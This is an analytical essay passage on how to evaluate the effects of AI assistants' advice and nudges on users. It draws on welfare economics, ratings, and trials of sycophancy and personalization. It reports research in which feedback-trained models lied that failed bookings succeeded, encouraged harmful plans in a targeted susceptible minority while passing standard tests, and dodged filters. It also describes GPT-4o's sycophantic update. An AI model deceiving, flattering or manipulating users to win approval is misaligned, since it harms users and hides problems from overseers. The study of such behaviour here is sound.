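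A bigger limitation is that few decisions people bring to an assistant have an answer anyone can calculate. Choosing a phone plan does, because the plans differ only in cost. The car experiment could allow for differences in taste because participants had already said what each car was worth to them, apart from gas. For soda, the researchers had to use dietitians as the standard, and for lifetime saving they used economic theory, which may not match what a particular user wants. No such standard exists for a weekly dinner with friends, or for most of what people ask an assistant about a job or a relationship. An assistant could therefore give excellent advice about phone plans and still talk its users out of dinners they would have been glad to have.

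## Choices that the influence itself has shaped

Suppose the assistant talks a user out of Friday dinners out, and a year later the user is glad. That doesn't by itself show that the messages helped, because a year of messages about money may also have changed how much the user cares about eating out. Someone whose wants have changed in this way would approve of the result whether or not it was good for them.

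Suppose four restaurant dinners a month cost $160 and the user at first values them at $240. A year later, the user has come to see restaurants as wasteful and values the same dinners at $100.

| | Value of the dinners | Cost | Effect of giving them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the messages | $240 | $160 | −$80 a month |
| After a year of messages | $100 | $160 | +$60 a month |

The user ranks the same two outcomes in opposite orders before and after the messages, and isn't confused about the facts either time. A price list at the end of the year could measure a gain of $60 a month from the messages, and one at the start could measure a loss of $80. Measuring the user's bias doesn't help either, because the messages have changed what the dinners are worth to the user.

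Later approval is still often good evidence. Someone who starts cooking because of a message and enjoys it has learned something they didn't know before. But people usually learn about a nudge while it is influencing them. By the time the New York households knew enough about their energy reports to say what they would pay for them, a winter of receiving the reports may also have changed how they felt about using gas.

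A holdout group can at least reveal that a change has happened. If users who received the messages value a dinner out at $25 and users in the holdout group value it at $60, the messages have shifted users' valuations, but the comparison can't show which valuation to use.

### Ranking only what a person's choices agree on

Economists encountered a version of this problem when they found that people choose differently depending on the time of day, the order of the options or the default. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a way to judge welfare without deciding which of a person's conflicting choices reflects their true preference. The method ranks option A above option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, under any condition the analyst accepts as a guide to welfare, and it leaves all other pairs unranked.

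A user can have takeout, leftovers or cereal for dinner. The user picks leftovers when planning in the morning but takeout in the evening, and never picks cereal when either of the others is available. So takeout and leftovers both rank above cereal, but neither ranks above the other. Advice that moves this user from cereal to leftovers makes them better off, but these choices don't show whether advice that moves them from takeout to leftovers does.

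Bernheim and Rangel prove that a series of supposed improvements under the rule can't bring a person back to where they started, and that the rule ranks as many pairs as possible without overruling a choice that the analyst has accepted. In money terms, it produces a range instead of a single figure. If both selves in the dinner example count, giving up the dinners is worth between −$80 and +$60 a month. This range reflects both selves' valuations, but the company can't use it to decide whether to send the messages because it includes both losses and gains.

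Excluding some choices narrows the range, and the favored grounds for excluding a choice are that the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left and step in front of a car, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. A simple test of knowledge may be enough to establish such a misunderstanding. If the assistant wrongly told the user that rent was overdue, an evaluator could discard the choices that followed, but these grounds don't apply when an accurate message changed the user's tastes.

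Bernheim and Rangel think a company can't determine which of its users' choices to respect by asking them, because the answer is just another choice. Some people hold that choices made in advance are wiser because temptation is absent, while others hold that people appreciate a pleasure properly only in the moment and overthink it beforehand. A user who confirms a dining budget on Sunday afternoon is again choosing in advance, so the confirmation can't settle which view is right.

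The theory also leaves the analyst to decide whether a changed taste creates a conflict. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of a person's circumstances, since wanting food when hungry doesn't contradict not wanting it after lunch. But they treat exposure to an arbitrary number as a condition that can sway a choice without changing what the options are worth. A new dislike of restaurants could go in either category. If it is like hunger, the later self's ranking is correct for that self, and the messages have done it no harm. If it is like the arbitrary number, both rankings stand and still conflict.

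How much this matters depends on how the nudge works. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2011) found this for American workplace pensions, where workers tend to stick with whatever contribution rate their employer sets as the default. If they do so out of procrastination or inattention, the different ways of judging welfare nearly agree. The best default then tends to be the highest rate that the employer matches, and with a generous match, a default of zero can cost workers 2% of their earnings or more.

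If the default instead works as an anchor, changing which rate seems right to people, the judgments differ widely. Bernheim and colleagues consider judging defaults by what workers would choose without an anchor. By that standard the default makes little difference to workers, and since higher contributions cost employers and the government money, the best default is zero. Their data seem to favor the anchoring explanation.

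The same distinction applies to an assistant. A reminder that a bill is due tomorrow draws the user's attention to it, which is beneficial by most ways of judging welfare. A proposed dining cap of $450 also gives the user an idea of what a sensible person spends, so its benefit is harder to establish even if the user sticks to it.

### People whom the default doesn't move

A company rarely sees the same person choose under two defaults, so it can't tell who would choose the same thing under both. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, show that it can still learn what these consistent people want by looking at those who choose against the default.

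The data come from a large American firm that switched in 1998 from asking new employees to sign up for its pension plan to enrolling them automatically. Under the old policy 49.1% joined, and under the new one 85.9% stayed in. Suppose the default never pushes anyone away from the option it favors. Then the 49.1% who joined under the old policy would participate under either, and the 14.1% who opted out under the new one would stay out under either. The default doesn't affect these two groups, which make up 63.2% of employees. Of these, 49.1 out of 63.2, or 77.7%, prefer to participate.

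The other 36.8% follow whichever default they are given, so the enrollment figures alone don't show what they want. Goldin and Reck estimate that 70.9% of them prefer to participate, assuming they have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay. If instead people choose actively when they have more at stake, the estimate drops to 56.1%.

An AI company could apply the method to a feature like ChatGPT's weekly finances update by randomly turning it on by default for some users and off for others. Suppose 80% keep it when it starts on, but only 15% turn it on when it starts off. The people with a settled preference are the 15% who want it and the 20% who don't, so 43% of them want the update. Looking only at users who started with it on would suggest that 80% want it.

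The method assumes that the default changes what people choose but not what they prefer. Goldin and Reck find it hard to imagine that the design of an enrollment form affects how much someone wants to save, and that seems right. The assumption is much less safe for a year of conversation with an assistant. A persuasive assistant could change what users want so thoroughly that they would later choose the same thing under any default, and the method would then treat those choices as revealing their true preferences. It also can't detect a mistake that people make under both defaults.

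### When people use a product more than it benefits them

There is evidence from social media that heavy use can be a poor guide to whether users benefit. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a 2020 experiment that tested two interventions on social media and smartphone use. The participants were roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, according to a summary by The Hamilton Project (2026).

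One intervention paid people for three weeks to use six kinds of apps less. Use fell by about 56 minutes a day, and it was still about 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended. Because the drop outlasted the payments, the economists infer that using the apps is partly a habit. The other intervention let people set daily time limits on their own phones. Use fell by about 22 minutes a day, although nobody was paid to set limits and people with perfect self-control would not need them.

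From these responses, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song modeled how much people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems, and concluded that such problems cause 31% of social media use. Calling that 31% harmful means giving a user's earlier decision to set a limit priority over their later wish to keep scrolling. Bernheim and Rangel would say that the choices alone don't justify this. Participants' reports offer some further support. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, they said they were less likely to lose sleep over their phones or to use them to procrastinate.

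A product can also keep users by making life worse for those who leave. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put prices on deactivating their accounts for four weeks. If other students stayed on the platform, the average user wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. But users would have paid $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

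Economists usually value an app by asking users how much they would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By that measure, TikTok is worth $59 per user. Compared with a world where nobody on campus uses it, it is worth minus $28. It still makes sense for each student to keep an account, because being the only one without TikTok is worse than having it. The $59 therefore includes the harm of being left out, along with whatever is good about the videos.

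Whether AI assistants create similar traps is unknown, but they could. Koralus points out that giving up a powerful assistant is harder for people who routinely compete with others who use one. A job applicant might demand $100 to write cover letters without AI this month and still prefer that no applicant had it. A company could check for this by asking its users both of the students' questions. A budgeting assistant probably has little of this problem, because one person's budgeting doesn't make a neighbor's finances worse.

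### Objectives for a system that can change its user

A developer has to train an AI system toward some objective, whereas an economist with two conflicting valuations can report both. The choice of objective determines whether changing the user counts as success. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight candidate objectives.

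The analysis starts from a standard model in AI called a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The goal of training is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

Carroll and colleagues add the user's cognitive state, θ (theta), which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the user evaluates what happens. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. The total score over H steps becomes

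U = R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(step H)

and the developer has to decide which θ to use at each step. When no policy is best according to every θ that the user could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous."

The Friday dinners fit this model. Each month the assistant either sends messages or stays silent. A month of messages gives the user the new taste, and a silent month brings back the old one. A month of messages scores −80 by the old taste and +60 by the new one, and a silent month scores 0 by both.

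Suppose the system's objective is to satisfy the user as they are at each moment. The first month of messages scores −80, because the user still has the old taste, and each later month scores +60. The total reaches −20 after two months and +40 after three, so a system that plans three months ahead or more does best by changing the user's taste. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person who can change once and not change back. If the change raises the long-run average score, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by causing it.

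| Objective | Whose view counts | Best policy for the dinners | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Send | Rewards making users easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Send, even with only a month to plan for | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Stay silent | Holds users to views they may outgrow |
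| Natural shifts reward | The views the user would have had without the system | Stay silent | Gives no credit for helping people improve on those views |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the system may not alter how those views develop | Stay silent | May forbid nearly everything useful |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, ignoring later steps | Stay silent | Allows influence that pays off at once, and limits what the system can do |
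| Privileged reward | A view that the developer selects | Depends on the selection | Somebody has to justify the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every view the user could come to have | Stay silent | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues compare the real-time objective to maximizing clicks in a recommender system, and the final objective to training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers.

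Using the user's initial view doesn't always remove the incentive. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it if he became one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even after he wants to stop. And if the company first records a user's preferences after a year of messages, it will treat the view those messages have already changed as the initial one, and the system will work to preserve it.

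Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem either. A system that does so would favor clickbait because it gets an immediate click, even though it makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system with a longer horizon could learn to avoid it.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, allows influence only when every possible version of the user would rate the result at least as highly as having no system at all. It then selects a policy such that no other passing policy is better for one version of the user without being worse for another. Catching a forgotten bill would pass easily. Bernheim and Rangel's rule similarly requires unanimity. But when the versions disagree, an economist leaves the two options unranked, whereas the system has to stay silent, which in the dinner example favors the old self.

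These deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show that assistants often change what people want. The analysis also assumes that the developer knows every view the user could come to have and how those views would have developed without the system. Nobody knows this about a real user. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conflict remains even with perfect knowledge, so uncertainty can't be the cause.

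A more basic limitation is that the same scores can describe good and bad influence. In the paper's main example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist who then wants more conspiracy videos. The mathematics would be the same if the system turned a reluctant reader into someone who loves novels, though few people would object to that. To tell the cases apart, an evaluator needs facts that aren't in the scores, such as whether the messages were accurate and whether the user could have turned them off.

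People's wishes about being influenced would also help, but the model can't represent them directly. In another of the paper's examples, a user named Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her original request is useful information about what kind of influence she accepts, though it doesn't prove that her earlier self was right.

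### Autonomy and choice engines

All of these objectives measure success by how some version of the user rates the outcome. Koralus objects that a person can lose something important even when every rating is high. People partly discover what they value by making decisions, so an assistant that takes part in most decisions may gradually shape the standards its user judges them by, including the standards for deciding whether to keep using the assistant. He also worries that people who follow good defaults get less practice at adapting when circumstances change. He suggests that traditional pensions, which required few decisions from employees, left them less prepared when employers switched to plans that required more of them.

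He thinks personalization strengthens the objection. When a government puts a warning on every soda bottle, citizens can discuss it and complain. If each person gets a different message that nobody else sees, the public has little to argue about.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more optimistic. In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), he argues that AI systems that help people choose could save them time and money and protect their health by supplying information and correcting for biases that harm their future selves. He wants people to stay free to ignore the advice, since they care about different things. Personalization is an advantage because a system that knew who needed a warning about sugary drinks could warn only them. Sunstein also warns that self-interested companies could use the same tools to exploit people, and that AI may have its own biases.

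In his earlier book *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), Sunstein defends nudges in general by arguing that "both choice architecture and nudges are inevitable." This is true of some features of an assistant. A weekly update, for example, has to start either on or off. The argument is less convincing for an evening message, which the company could choose not to send. Koralus adds that people make many choices in about the same way however the options are presented, so influence is sometimes avoidable.

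The freedom to ignore advice also protects users less than it seems to, since hardly any of the New York households that disliked their energy reports opted out. And good targeting requires identifying who is making a mistake. Arithmetic is enough to do this for phone plans, but for Friday dinners it would take a judgment about what the user ought to want.

Koralus offers no measurements showing that people who rely on AI advice become worse at deciding for themselves. Researchers could look for this effect by withdrawing the advice and testing how well people decide without it. The loss of shared experience is real, but outsiders could recover some of it if companies let them inspect a random sample of the messages sent to users.

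Koralus's alternative is an assistant that works like a good philosophy tutor, asking questions that help users reach their own conclusions. Such an assistant would still influence users. Koralus acknowledges that a tutor's opinions affect which questions they ask. A year of well-chosen questions about restaurant bills could change a user's taste just as a year of advice could.

But he does offer a standard for telling better influence from worse: whether the person would still hold their judgment after considering the relevant questions. In his example, someone in a hurry is about to order fish and vegetables when a delivery app shows what's most popular in the area. They switch to that for fear of missing out, a reason they would reject if they stopped to think.

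An evaluator could turn this standard into an experiment. After a year of messages, a random half of the users who had given up their dinners would consider the strongest arguments on both sides, including what they used to enjoy about those evenings, and then say again what a dinner is worth to them. If their valuations rose from $25 back toward $60, the messages had produced a preference that didn't withstand reflection, and the users' earlier approval would be weak evidence of benefit. If the valuations stayed at $25, the case for trusting the new preference would be stronger, but not conclusive, because the questions the evaluator chose also influence the users.

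## User ratings and engagement as evidence of benefit

An experiment that follows users for a year and then tests their new preferences is slow and expensive. AI companies already get faster evidence from users, who rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down and sometimes choose the better of two replies. Companies also log how often people return and whether they keep paying.

Ratings and engagement data cost almost nothing to collect, and they let users judge for themselves what a good answer is. They can also reveal annoyance, which electricity meters couldn't. If many users press thumbs-down on the nightly note about dining, the company can learn within a day that something about it bothers them. Subscribers spend their own money, but they are paying for the whole assistant, not just the notes.

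### How ratings shape a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that users' reactions can affect a model both in training and in the decision to launch it. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, reward signals score the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much weight each one gets. To help decide whether to launch the model, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which a small number of users try it. The company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired replies and how much they use the model. The test measures the new model's effect on these reactions, not on how users' lives go.

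In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of good advice. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

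Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call." It finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version.

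OpenAI's explanation of the cause is plausible but hard to check, because it includes no figures for how much the thumbs data contributed. Its account of the launch decision is more informative, because users in the A/B test probably did like the new model, yet the company concluded within days that the model was worse for them.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It didn't give up on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right, and it suggests a thumbs-down is better evidence of harm than a thumbs-up is of benefit.

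### What people reward

OpenAI noted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. An obvious response is to tune a model to each person's own ratings. *PRISM-X* tested this with real users.

In 2023, 1,500 people had rated answers from 21 language models. The researchers used those ratings to tune a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Two years later, 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

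- a generic model with no extra tuning
- a model tuned on everyone's ratings together
- a model tuned on everyone's ratings that also learned a short numerical code for each person from that person's own ratings
- a model that had only a written description of the person in its instructions

Participants talked to all four models side by side about a subject of their choice, their values, a controversy, and their emotional well-being. After each round they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10.

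| Model | Chosen as best after one reply | Rating compared with generic | Weekly bid compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

People clearly preferred models tuned on ratings, but tuning to the individual added little. The poor result for written descriptions may not apply to leading assistants, because the researchers used small models and simple instructions.

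The bids were hypothetical. The researchers used an incentive-compatible procedure, but it gives people no reason to bid carefully when nobody has to pay. The highest bid and the highest rating went to the same option 72% of the time, so the bids may be little more than ratings expressed in dollars.

Part of the tuned models' appeal was length. An extra 100 characters in the first reply went with 57% higher odds that a participant would choose it. The individually tuned model kept some of its advantage after the researchers allowed for this. They also had another AI model grade the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits:

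| Trait | Increase from tuning | Rating points per extra point of the trait | Implied gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, concrete content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The gains are only rough because they are based on correlations, but they suggest that people rewarded useful detail more than flattery. A developer who trains on the overall rating gets both detail and flattery, because the rating doesn't separate them.

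Engagement was a poor predictor of which model people said they preferred. The model that a participant wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated favorite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four models. A company that chose models by engagement would often not pick the one its users say they want.

Participants also found it more acceptable for a system to learn their preferences from their ratings and stated wishes than from their demographics, chat history or psychological traits (74 versus 53 on a 100-point scale). Ratings are therefore arguably a more respectful basis for personalization.

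### Advice that users like too much

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how sycophantic advice affects the people who receive it. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one test, the models were given 2,000 Reddit posts by people the community had judged to be in the wrong, and they sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models, which included GPT-4o, are no longer current, so the rates may have changed.

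They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. One version of the model endorsed the participants' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved.

| Outcome, on a seven-point scale | Effect of the sycophantic version |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
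| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.61 |

An A/B test between these two versions would have favored the sycophantic one on both ratings and return visits. The assistant's response also affects the friend who doesn't get an apology, but that friend can't rate it.

It is less certain that the participants themselves were worse off. Hearing that you were right feels good, which is itself a benefit, and some of these people may have been right. The experiment also had no neutral version of the model, so some of the gap may reflect criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Longer trials are needed to show whether the change in intentions lasts beyond a single conversation.

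Experienced advisers may share some of users' tastes. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) recruited people such as teachers, counselors and fitness coaches to judge replies to Reddit posts about self-discipline. Without knowing the source of each reply, the judges rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. The models' rankings also changed when the judges were asked about long-term benefit instead of overall effectiveness. A company that asks only whether an answer was good may therefore choose a different model from one that asks whether it will help in the long run, though both judgments are guesses.

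### Influence that doesn't affect ratings

People can also think less of an adviser without becoming harder to influence. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 801 people read replies labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. They trusted the replies labeled human more and rated them higher, but the label had no detectable effect on how much a sycophantic reply changed their judgment.

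*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found that personalization can change decisions while ratings stay the same. The researchers asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies' stocks, discuss them with an AI model, and rank them again. The companies were real but anonymous, and no ranking was clearly correct. The model argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers assigned in rotation. For half the participants, it also tied its arguments to facts about them, such as their job, income, household and values. The evidence and the order of the arguments were the same for both groups.

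With this personalization, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% without it. But it had no detectable effect on any of seven ratings of the AI, including the quality of its answers, trust in it and willingness to use it again. For every rating except likeability, the data made an effect larger than 0.4 standard deviations unlikely, although the researchers chose that limit after collecting the data. A separate form of personalization, matching the model's tone to the participant's personality, had no reliable effect on decisions or ratings.

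Because the researchers assigned the recommendations in rotation, the advice did not depend on what suited each investor. In the model that Allcott and colleagues use, such advice only adds noise to people's decisions. Participants who began furthest from the AI's ranking moved furthest toward it, partly because they had more room to move, but they were also more likely to think the ranking was wrong.

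The effect may be weaker when money is at stake. Nobody in the experiment bought any stock, and personalization had no detectable effect on how likely participants said they were to invest in each company. Participants who received personalized arguments did feel more influenced than those who did not (5.2 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale). A company could improve its user ratings with little effort by asking users how influenced they felt, as well as whether they liked the answer.

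### When a model learns to win approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of how badly training on user feedback can go. They had language models play users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and repeatedly retrained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on that feedback. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users reacted badly to news of the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support for a harmful plan, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.

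The model learned to give harmful encouragement even when only 2% of users rewarded it for doing so. It identified those users from cues in their background and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations could stop the lies about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of traveling, for example by bringing up the weather.

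The researchers deliberately chose settings where they expected trouble, and they wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation. Later evidence from real people supports a milder version of the result. This evidence includes the GPT-4o update the next spring and *PRISM-X*, which found a modest increase in sycophancy after tuning on real ratings.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real conversations with Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. When the distortion appeared to have happened, approval was well below average if it affected the user's values or actions, but above average if it affected their beliefs. A likely reason is that people who regret acting on advice know it was bad, while people who have come to believe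 something false don't know it's false. Ratings can therefore help identify advice that users regret following, but will tend to miss false beliefs.

None of these studies of real users shows a model singling out a susceptible minority, but a company that looked only at average ratings probably wouldn't notice if its model did.

### Simulated users

Williams and colleagues simulated their users partly because deploying the models to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Developers also use simulated users to test personalization cheaply. *PRISM-X* tested how well simulated users stand in for people by repeating its experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics, values and stated preferences.

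The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as real users did, but they poorly predicted what a particular person would like. When they held their own conversations, they chose the person's favorite model 32% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Letting them read the person's actual conversations raised this to 40%. By comparison, people's own ratings identified the model they ranked first 69% of the time.

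Some of the errors had nothing to do with the person being simulated. Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the first model in a shuffled list best 45% of the time and the last model best only 7% of the time. They also preferred general policy debates to the more personal or politically sensitive subjects that real people raised, and they flattered the assistant, which real users rarely did.

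In the human conversations, a more sycophantic message from either side tended to make the other side's next message more sycophantic. In the simulated ones, the model became less sycophantic after a more sycophantic message from the user. Testing for sycophancy with simulated users could therefore miss mutual flattery that escalates with real ones.

GPT-4o is an old model, and researchers have since developed better ways to simulate people. But matching the overall ranking of models isn't enough to evaluate a nudge. A nudge's value depends on which people respond to it, and simulated users were worst at predicting individuals.

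### Asking again after the outcome

A possible repair is to collect ratings later, when people know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the observation that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its results, and the advice itself can distort the prediction. In simplified form:

immediate rating ≈ benefit the user expects after the conversation

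hindsight rating ≈ benefit the user gets from the resulting decision

An assistant can raise a user's rating by making the user too optimistic, but it can improve the user's outcome only by leading them to a better decision.

Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes because waiting for real ones would make training slow and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical. In their main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. A language model plays the shopper and decides what to buy. An evaluator, also a language model, compares the chatbot's service with another interaction only after the simulation reveals whether the product has the feature. The chatbot trains on these comparisons.

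The researchers scored each purchasing decision separately from the ratings. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8. As a chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, its ratings rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, both the ratings and the score rose.

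Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Participants rated the service right after deciding, and again after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
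| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, although one chatbot left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Asking the same people again revealed the difference.

This is good evidence that hindsight helps when the outcome is easy to check. Participants found out within minutes whether a television had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in several stages. The result of taking career advice, for instance, may be unclear for years and depend on much else. And when influence has changed what a person wants, even a well-informed rating may reflect the change.

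The experiment has another gap that matters for a budgeting assistant. Participants who didn't buy anything got no new information before rating the service again, so those the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase couldn't know it. The evening messages work mainly by persuading people not to buy things. A user who skips dinner with friends can see the $40 still in the account but never finds out how the evening would have gone. The company could fill part of this gap by switching the messages off in randomly chosen weeks and asking users who went out to dinner, a few days later, whether they were glad they went.

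## Randomized trials of AI advice and personalization

When researchers ask users whether they are glad they followed some advice, the users have to judge its effect themselves. A randomized trial removes that step, because researchers can compare the mood, sleep and friendships of people who got the advice with those of people who didn't.

### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

The trial closest to ordinary use of an assistant comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 British adults who broadly matched the census. Each participant picked health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their life. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with GPT-4o.

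The adviser had eight versions, one for each combination of three two-way settings. The model's instructions either stressed safety or barely mentioned it, and called for either specific steps or general advice. The model also either received the participant's questionnaire answers and demographic details or didn't. A ninth group, the control group, talked with GPT-4o about a hobby. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

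By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Personalization raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, and neither of the other two settings had a reliable effect. People didn't seem more careful when more was at stake. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice. That chatbot had no instructions to give advice, but it made about four suggestions in every ten replies. The trial therefore compares AI advice about a personal problem with AI advice about a hobby.

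All these figures are self-reports. A participant may want to seem cooperative, or may credit the chatbot with a doctor's appointment they were going to make anyway. Equal exaggeration in both groups wouldn't affect the 16-point gap between them, but the gap would be biased if people feel more pressure to say they did something about their health than about a hobby such as watercolors. A budgeting assistant with access to bank records could check some of what its users report, because a canceled subscription shows up in the account.

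### Which comparison gives which sign

Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires, on topics such as depression, anxiety, sleep and social life, into a single score. They took the score before the chat, right after it and at the follow-up. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so the differences in the table are small.

| Difference in the change in well-being | Randomized? | Right after the chat | Two to three weeks later |
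|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice compared with hobby chat | Yes | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Personalized advice compared with hobby chat | Yes | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Followed personal advice compared with didn't | No | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| Followed hobby advice compared with didn't | No | +0.13 | +0.17 |

Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference was no longer detectable.

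Summaries of the short-term result differ, even within the paper. The abstract, which compares the advice groups with the hobby group, says that personal advice temporarily reduced well-being. The discussion, which compares how people felt before and after the chat, says that the conversations temporarily boosted it. Both statements can be true if most people felt better afterward and the hobby group improved more.

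The comparison with the hobby group is the more trustworthy of the two because the researchers randomly assigned people to groups. Every participant talked to an AI model, so the trial doesn't show how people would have felt after reading a magazine for 20 minutes, or after only answering the same questions twice.

The bottom half of the table shows why it can be misleading to evaluate advice by comparing users who take it with users who don't. People who followed personal advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the gap was at least as large for hobby advice. Tips about board games are unlikely to help sleep and anxiety as much as advice about a person's health. A likelier explanation is that people whose lives are already improving are also more likely to act on suggestions. Some people may also report both following the advice and improving because they think the researchers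 hope for it.

### How much the null result rules out

The 95% range for the difference at follow-up runs from −0.07 to 0.04. This excludes a large average benefit over talking about hobbies, but not a modest benefit for a minority. Discussing a problem made people 16 percentage points more likely to act on advice. If each additional person who did so gained 0.11, the group average would rise by only about 0.02, too little to distinguish from zero in this trial.

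Personalization produced the only positive result among the randomized comparisons. At follow-up, participants whose adviser had seen their details scored 0.05 higher than those whose adviser hadn't (range 0.01 to 0.08). The increase in how many people followed the advice is too small to explain this difference. Personalization added only about four followers per hundred people, so each of them would have had to gain about 1.2 points, more than ten times the gap between people who followed personal advice and people who didn't. If the effect is real, most of the benefit must have gone to people who would have followed the advice anyway, perhaps because the advice suited them better.

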